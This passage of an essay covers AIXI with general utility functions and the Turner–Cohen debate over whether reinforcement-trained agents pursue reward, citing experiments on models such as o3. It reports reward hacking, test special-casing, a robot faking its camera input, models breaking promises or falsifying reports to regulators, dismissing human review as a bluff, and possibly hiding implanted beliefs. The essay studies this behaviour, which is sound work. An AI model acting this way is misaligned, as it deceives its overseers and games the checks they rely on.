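Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent can press a button at any step. Only the first press counts, and it is worth 1 − 1/t at step t, with no discounting. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9 and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets 0.

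Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*, meaning that a long enough initial part of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. Discounted reward has this property. With weights of 2⁻ᵗ and rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after step 10 can change the total by at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. A goal that scores 1 if the house never burns down and 0 if it does is not continuous, because a fire could reduce the score from 1 to 0 no matter how long the house has stood. The designer could make it continuous by giving less weight to later fires, but the robot would then do less to prevent them.

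A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approximate it from below by printing a rising series of lower bounds that approach it, even if there is no way to tell how close the latest bound is. As their second main result, Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a utility function is continuous, never negative and lower semicomputable, then the highest Choquet value that any policy can achieve is also lower semicomputable.

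If the designer sets her own scores for unfinished histories, the value estimated partway through the computation may not be a lower bound on the true value. A program that has printed nothing for an hour may have stopped, or it may print a percept in the next minute. As the computation runs, the known probability that histories continue can only rise, so the apparent probability that they end can only fall. A late percept can therefore lower the estimate if ending is worth more than the worst continuation. Otherwise, it can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged.

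This is a mathematical reason to prefer utility functions that never score ending above the worst continuation. It is a weak reason for a designer, who might want a robot to stop rather than flood the house. The practical gain is mixed. The agent remains uncomputable, and one method Leike and Hutter give for approximating AIXI needs only a weaker property. But Wyeth and Hutter note that the stronger property can help prove a convergence result for AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length.

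Unfinished histories may be avoidable. In *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, from August 2026, Wyeth proves that a computer can approximate, given ever more computing time, a mixture that contains only predictors whose probabilities add up to 1. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that this was impossible. The algorithm uses each program to generate probabilities, and if a program stops supplying valid ones, a fixed rule supplies the rest. The new mixture predicts some infinite sequences less well than Solomonoff's does, but an AIXI built on it would never have to score an unfinished history. By choosing how to score histories in which the camera goes black permanently, its designer could still decide how strongly it should avoid being destroyed.

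### Can the new agent still fake its inputs?

Like Dewey's agent, an AIXI with a general utility function can still have a reason to fake its observations. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each minute in which its camera shows a clean floor. The designer knows that the robot can load a filter into the camera software, so she subtracts 100 points for doing so. The robot has an hour. If it spends one minute taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, it can earn points for the other 59 minutes without incurring the penalty.

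| Plan | Minutes of clean pictures | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean for ten minutes, then watch the floor | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Load the filter | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 59 | 0 | 59 |

The penalty deters the robot from using the filter, so it uses the photograph instead. Alex Mennen (2012) raised this objection in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, against an earlier proposal for utility functions on actions and observations. Such a function can penalize a list of actions that look like tampering, but the agent will exploit any flaw in the list. The designer could add the photograph to the list, but the history records only the commands the robot sent to its arm, and whether those commands covered the lens or hung a picture on the wall depends on where things were in the room.

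Mennen proposed scoring the program that generates the world, together with the agent's actions. The agent then maximizes

Σ U(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that fits its history,

where U works out everything that happens in q and decides how good it is. A photograph on the lens doesn't improve this score, because the floor in q stays dirty. Wyeth and Hutter count this proposal among those that their framework covers. A designer can turn U into a function of the history by averaging it over the programs that fit. If 90 percent of the weight is on programs with a clean floor and 10 percent on programs with a dirty floor and a photograph, the history scores 0.9. A utility function on histories can therefore express a goal about hidden facts, as Hibbard's did with a learned model of the world, but only if the designer supplies the rule for inferring those facts.

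In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth doesn't expect it to be easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful, and says that the paper doesn't address this problem directly. One obstacle is that AIXI's programs only have to print what the agent perceives. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth notes that such a program has no distinct part that a designer could identify as people. The same is true of floors. One program might simulate the whole house, while another computes what the floor looks like only when the camera faces it. If both print the same percepts, the agent can't tell them apart by observation, yet a designer who wants U to depend on the floor has to identify it in both.

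## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning have the goal the models stipulate?

The person who defines an AIXI-like agent chooses its goal, such as reward or a clean floor, but developers who train a neural network with rewards can't choose its goal directly. They choose a grader (the program or person that scores the network's behavior) and an algorithm that adjusts the network in response to the scores. Which goal the network ends up with, if any, is an empirical question. In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner argued that the goal will usually not be reward. Michael Cohen disagreed, and experiments on language models from 2025 and 2026 have given some support to each of them.

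### What the training algorithm does with a reward

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) treats answering a question as reinforcement learning with a single step. The policy π receives a question x and produces an answer y with probability π(y | x), and the grader gives the answer a reward R(x, y). The developers want to raise the expected reward,

E[r] = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y), summed over the possible answers y.

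A policy-gradient algorithm lets the policy produce an answer, takes its reward r, and changes the network's weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(y | x).

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of weight change that makes this answer more likely, and α is a small constant. The rule works because ∇π = π · ∇ log π, so the gradient of the expected reward is the average of r · ∇ log π over the policy's own answers.

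Suppose the household robot chooses each minute between cleaning and staying in its dock. It has a single weight θ and cleans with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. If θ is 0, α is 1, and the robot cleans, a reward of 1 makes the rule raise θ by 0.5, which raises the probability of cleaning to 0.62. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 0.73, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5. The reward only scales the change to the policy, so the robot itself never needs to receive it.

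*Physics of RL* describes the limiting case, in which a model earns high reward just by memorizing a table of good actions for every training environment. Turner argues that in less extreme cases, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If the robot drove toward a patch of dirt because its camera picked out the dirt, the update strengthens the connection between seeing dirt and driving toward it, but doesn't by itself create a thought about the button. When asked why an early agent wouldn't think "cleaning leads to reward" and have that thought strengthened, Turner replied by asking why an agent in a blue room wouldn't think "cleaning leads to blue walls".

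If the robot can reach the remote, the sum for E[r] also includes pressing the button, with a reward of 1 compared with, say, 0.9 for cleaning. But this term is weighted by how often the policy presses. If the robot presses with a probability of one in a million each minute, the chance that it presses at least once in 10,000 minutes of training is about 1 percent. If it never presses, no update favors pressing. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action, and Turner points out that an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

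If the agent pressed the button by accident early in training, it would become more likely to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee what pressing would do to it. By then he expects the agent to care about something else, such as clean floors, and to leave the button alone because it would foresee that pressing would change what it cares about. Hibbard gave the same reason for avoiding methamphetamine.

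### Reward without the task, or the task without reward

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it collects a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Of the two hypothetical chess programs, only the collector is a reward optimizer. To test the robot, we could let it choose between pressing the button while the floor stays dirty and cleaning the floor without reward while the radio link is down. The result depends only on what the robot chooses, so the robot could count as a reward optimizer even if nothing in its network represented reward.

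AIXI is also a reward maximizer, as Turner agrees. He expects it would kill its users and then wirehead forever, unless they gave it something like a constant reward. But he knows of no real training method that has AIXI as its limit, so he thinks this has no practical relevance to alignment.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for policies that get high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot received reward exactly when the floor was clean, training favored policies that lead to clean floors as much as policies that lead to reward. If the clean floor was also the only shiny surface in the house, training equally favored policies that seek shiny surfaces. Similarly, evolution selected people for the number of their descendants, but most people don't try to maximize that number.

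*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* agrees with Turner but makes a narrower claim, that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. It adds that the researchers who design the algorithms do pursue high reward. Turner commented on the post that the selection pressure these researchers apply was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

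The update rule and the selection argument support the narrower claim well. They give less support to Turner's prediction that trained agents won't mainly value reward, because training can often produce a goal even when it doesn't have to. His 2022 essay describes one way this could happen. If an agent trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens the skills it requires, but every task could also strengthen the habit of thinking about reward.

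In 2025 Turner added a note conceding that he had overlooked the effect of pretraining. Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, some of it about rewards, tests and graders, so it can already think about what its grader will reward. Suppose 1 percent of its attempts begin with such a thought, and 60 percent of those succeed, compared with 50 percent of the rest. In 1,000 attempts, about six successes would then strengthen the habit of thinking about the grader. A robot that started with random weights would have no such thoughts for the algorithm to strengthen. Turner wrote that training on human feedback may well reinforce these thoughts, and that the question is empirical.

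### Learning to play an unfamiliar game

Cohen's reply begins with his example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each 50 times. No fixed habit can solve this task. Suppose every game contains ten kinds of object, and only one of them, different from game to game, earns a point. An agent that always goes for coins averages 5 points per game, because it earns 50 points in one game out of ten and none in the others. An agent that tries a different object on each play until one scores, then sticks with it, averages 45.5. Training on such games strongly favors policies that treat the score as evidence of success and test what produces it.

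Cohen raised this with Turner's side on Twitter. They answered that the agent could start with expectations about what counts as success in a game and revise them as it plays, as people do. Cohen considers this just another description of deliberately optimizing reward. He added that an agent that had found this strategy useful in new games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would discover that it works there too.

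On Hear This Idea, a host imagined many versions of the video game character Mario, with training favoring those that score best. The best ones might eventually pay attention to the pixels that show the score. Cohen said that such an agent would probably try to interfere with its view of the score, to find out whether to aim at the score itself or at the things that usually raise it.

This last step doesn't follow from success at the games. In every game, a high score coincided with success, so training rewarded both a policy whose goal is a high score and a policy that uses the score to learn how to play well. An agent can understand exactly what produces reward without making reward its goal. A critic of Cohen's argument gave the example of a monk who knows that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, but refuses it because he also knows that it would change what he lives for.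 Cohen has shown that a versatile agent needs to form hypotheses about where its score comes from. If Turner's view requires that trained agents never think about reward, it is wrong about such agents, but his test is about what they choose after they have thought about it.

### Searching for reward

The disagreement partly depends on the algorithm. AIXI predicts the reward of every plan and chooses the best, so it immediately switches to any plan it expects to bring more reward, even one it has never tried. A policy shaped by past rewards has no step that predicts and compares the rewards of plans.

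Developers already use a simple kind of search with language models. They have the model write n answers, score each with a program that predicts the grader's judgment, and keep the answer with the highest score. Suppose 1 percent of the model's answers are nonsense that happens to fool the scoring program completely. If the model writes one answer, the user gets nonsense 1 percent of the time. If it writes 100, the chance that at least one is nonsense is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and the search will then pick a nonsense answer. The system as a whole behaves more like AIXI because it searches for the answer with the highest predicted reward, even though the model itself hasn't changed and may not have reward as its goal.

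Turner accepts that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from explicit search on a reward criterion. He doesn't extend this to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches through possible moves but relies on a trained network to evaluate positions. Others think AlphaZero does optimize reward, because its search favors moves with the highest estimated chance of winning, and it gets reward for winning. It's hard to see what difference this makes in ordinary chess. The two descriptions could lead to different predictions only if AlphaZero had an option such as the collector's button.

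Policy-gradient training can also produce a policy that itself does something like search. Suppose an agent has two levers, one that gives a reward 80 percent of the time and one that does so 20 percent of the time, and the levers occasionally swap. A network with no memory, trained while the left lever was better, keeps pulling left after a swap until further training slowly changes its weights. A network that receives its past rewards as input can learn to detect the swap. If it starts with odds of about 1 to 1,000 that the levers have just swapped, each failure on the left multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After five failures in a row, the odds are just above even, and the network switches to the right lever without any change to its weights.

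So a training algorithm that only strengthens past behavior can create an agent that tracks reward as it acts. The language models in the experiments below read long inputs and reason before they answer, which makes them more like the second network. But the lever game doesn't show whether reward is their goal, because the only thing to do in it is collect reward.

### What human motivation shows

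Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope regard people as evidence that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent whose goal is reward. On their account, the brain has built-in circuits that release reward, and people learn much of what they value through reinforcement. Yet people come to care about dogs, friends and putting things right, and mostly don't pursue the reward signal in their own brains.

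Cohen rejects the comparison because people are not pure reinforcement learners. Many people remember being attracted to others before any romantic touch had rewarded them for it. If genes can produce such desires directly, the fact that people don't pursue reward is weak evidence about an agent whose only source of goals is reward. Turner's defenders reply that this misdescribes their view, which also includes learning by prediction and the built-in reward circuits.

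Cohen's point limits his own argument when the agent is a language model, because such a model isn't a pure reinforcement learner either. Before its first reward, it has already learned a great deal from text about what people want and how they talk about it. If influences other than reward explain why people don't pursue reward, they might keep a language model from pursuing it too, although the same text also taught the model about graders.

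Cohen also answered the comparison with evolution by telling the podcast's hosts that evolution is a slow and crude optimizer, which has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could try out policies in imagined situations, including ones with sperm banks, and correct any policy that didn't use them. He therefore expects better algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that don't maximize reward. This is plausible if developers train their agents on imagined opportunities to tamper and reward them for taking them. But developers who noticed such an opportunity would more likely penalize agents for taking it.

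Human motives don't clearly support either side. Turner thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He concludes that people care about reward to some extent, and expects capable trained agents to care about it too, though not as their main motive.

### Bad habits from honest answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), which Turner supervised, reports an experiment in which a model became more likely to cheat although every answer it trained on was honest. The experimenters gave the language model GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a few tests, one of them wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. When told to pass the tests even by special-casing, or it wouldn't be rewarded, the model cheated in 28 percent of its answers.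 The experimenters kept 146 answers, all honest, removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompts, and trained the model on the result.

After this training, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before. The increase was nearly as large as the one from training only on cheating answers with the original prompts. One reader objected that this comparison is unfair, since a model trained with the encouraging prompt may just learn to follow it. The final answers were honest, but half of the reasoning passages before them mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them.

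Turner saw this as a success for the view that training strengthens the computations behind an action as well as the action. A commenter pointed out that the experiment shows only that training on written reasoning makes a model write more such reasoning, which doesn't establish which hidden computations a reward would strengthen. The experimenters also used ordinary imitation of selected answers, with no reward signal. The same training reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. So the experiment demonstrates a learned habit but gives no evidence that the model has reward as its goal.

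The behavior of the self-grading models in Africa and Ting's experiment also looks like a learned shortcut. One of the models, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades but still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right. A single-minded reward maximizer that could always give itself full marks would have no reason either to do the arithmetic or to avoid it.

Reinforcement learning does seem to make models exploit flaws in their task specifications more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source models and found that training them to reason with reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits by 32 to 170 percent. How far a learned exploit spreads depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended a tendency to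 cheat to other problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. A shortcut confined to one kind of problem is a poor candidate for a goal, and although a tendency that spreads to new exploits is a better one, it could still be a broad habit.

### A field called "reward"

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to Turner's test. The user asks the model for an odd or an even number, and a field in the prompt hints that the opposite will earn reward. The models tested were versions of OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, from several stages of its development. Before any safety training, o3 followed the hint more often late in the reinforcement learning that built up its abilities than it had early on. The released version, which had been through safety training, followed it less often.

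The choice also depended on what the hint meant. The model followed the hint increasingly during training when the experimenters renamed the field "score" or "grade", but not when they named it "cost" or "loss". The late version followed hints written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being very hard to reason in. It sometimes followed the hint after being told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

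Because its behavior changed with the field's name, this version of o3 was doing something more general than following a fixed shortcut, such as copying whatever number is in a certain field. It sometimes chose the apparent reward over the user's request, but it received no reward for either number. The model was choosing between two written messages, and it may have interpreted the hint as a description of the real task.

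### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may take a statement in its prompt for a trick, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what the model believed before giving it the task. They trained it on about 9,200 invented documents, including news articles, memos and textbooks. In one version, the documents said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other version swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so they gave the model no AI behavior to imitate.

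The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool in a coding task that it could complete only with that tool.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late version believed the grader wanted the task done, it broke its promise about as often as it had before seeing any of the documents. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

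The documents gave the two parties opposite preferences because, when Højmark and colleagues described only one party's wishes in preliminary experiments, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same. One model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law prefers a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. This inference cannot explain the result when the documents say that the two parties want opposite things.

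They also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, and compared four stages of o3's training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, the leadership, and an invented European law. Its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. If the late version were only better at absorbing documents, those choices should have shifted too. The increase was clear in some sets of tasks but uncertain in others, and it comes from a single training run.

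The method was mostly correct in cases where Højmark and colleagues knew the right answer. They trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed to show that the copy trained to please users preferred them to the grader. They then tested models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the choice between two ways of building a list, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Nothing in the documents mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned a general interest in what graders want as well as the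 specific trick of editing tests.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that policies shaped by reward don't represent it, but weaker evidence for the hedonist assumption. The models chose between the preferences of two parties, and none of them could get a high reward that the grader wouldn't have wanted to give. The experiments therefore don't distinguish between what Cohen calls a distal hypothesis, about what the grader approves of, and a proximal hypothesis, about the number in memory. They also don't show that a model would tamper with that number to get more reward.

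### Wanting a high score for another reason

An agent may also want a high score as a means to something else. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* imagines aliens who train a human captive to predict alien text and operate on his brain whenever he gets it wrong. The captive doesn't value his score for its own sake, but he might still cheat to raise it because a high score ends the surgery. Similarly, an agent with some other goal might try to score well so that its developers don't change that goal.

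Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both kinds of model follow the grader as long as it has influence. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* has the same difficulty. A commenter there argued that a model with a long-term plan would be foolish to cheat so openly on a trivial task, because the developers would notice and train the cheating out. The experimenter replied that such a model might correctly expect that the developers wouldn't seriously retrain it over a number game. Open cheating is therefore only weak evidence against a careful long-term plan.

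Asking a model doesn't settle what its goal is either. OpenAI reported that by the end of this kind of training, o3's reasoning about how it was being tested was so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents in a hacking incident seemed mainly motivated by understanding how an evaluation scored them. This is compatible with wanting a high score for its own sake or for another reason.

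### Observations that would separate the explanations

Three kinds of situation would tell these possibilities apart, if researchers could set them up convincingly.

| Situation | Reward is the final goal | Learned shortcut | Reward is a means | The task is the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new way to raise the score, unlike any in training | Uses it | Usually misses it | Uses it if the score matters for its other goal | Leaves it alone |
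| A score that the model is sure will have no consequences | Still pursues it | Repeats the old trick | Loses interest | Does the task |
| A chance to overwrite the stored score against the grader's wishes | Overwrites it | Usually ignores it | Overwrites it if that helps its other goal | Leaves it alone |

Turner's prediction would gain support if models trained with much more reinforcement learning than o3 could explain exactly how to raise their stored score and had a safe opportunity to do so, but kept doing the task. It would also gain support if the preference for the grader that Højmark and colleagues measured stopped growing, or if safety training removed it in situations the training hadn't covered. The strongest evidence for Cohen's view would be a model that gives up some immediate reward to find out what its score depends on, and then pursues the stored number even where the grader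 would object.

Examining a network's internals can help answer part of this question. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that when researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward. So the representation affected what the model did. But a model whose only goal was to do its task well might also represent the grader, to work out what a vague instruction meant, and it too could earn less reward without that information.

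The second row of the table is the hardest to test because the model has to believe that its score no longer matters. If a model that seeks reward as a means suspects that somebody is still watching, it will keep pursuing the score and behave exactly like one that seeks reward for its own sake. Invented documents might persuade it that the score no longer matters, but Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognize implanted beliefs and hide how they would otherwise have acted.
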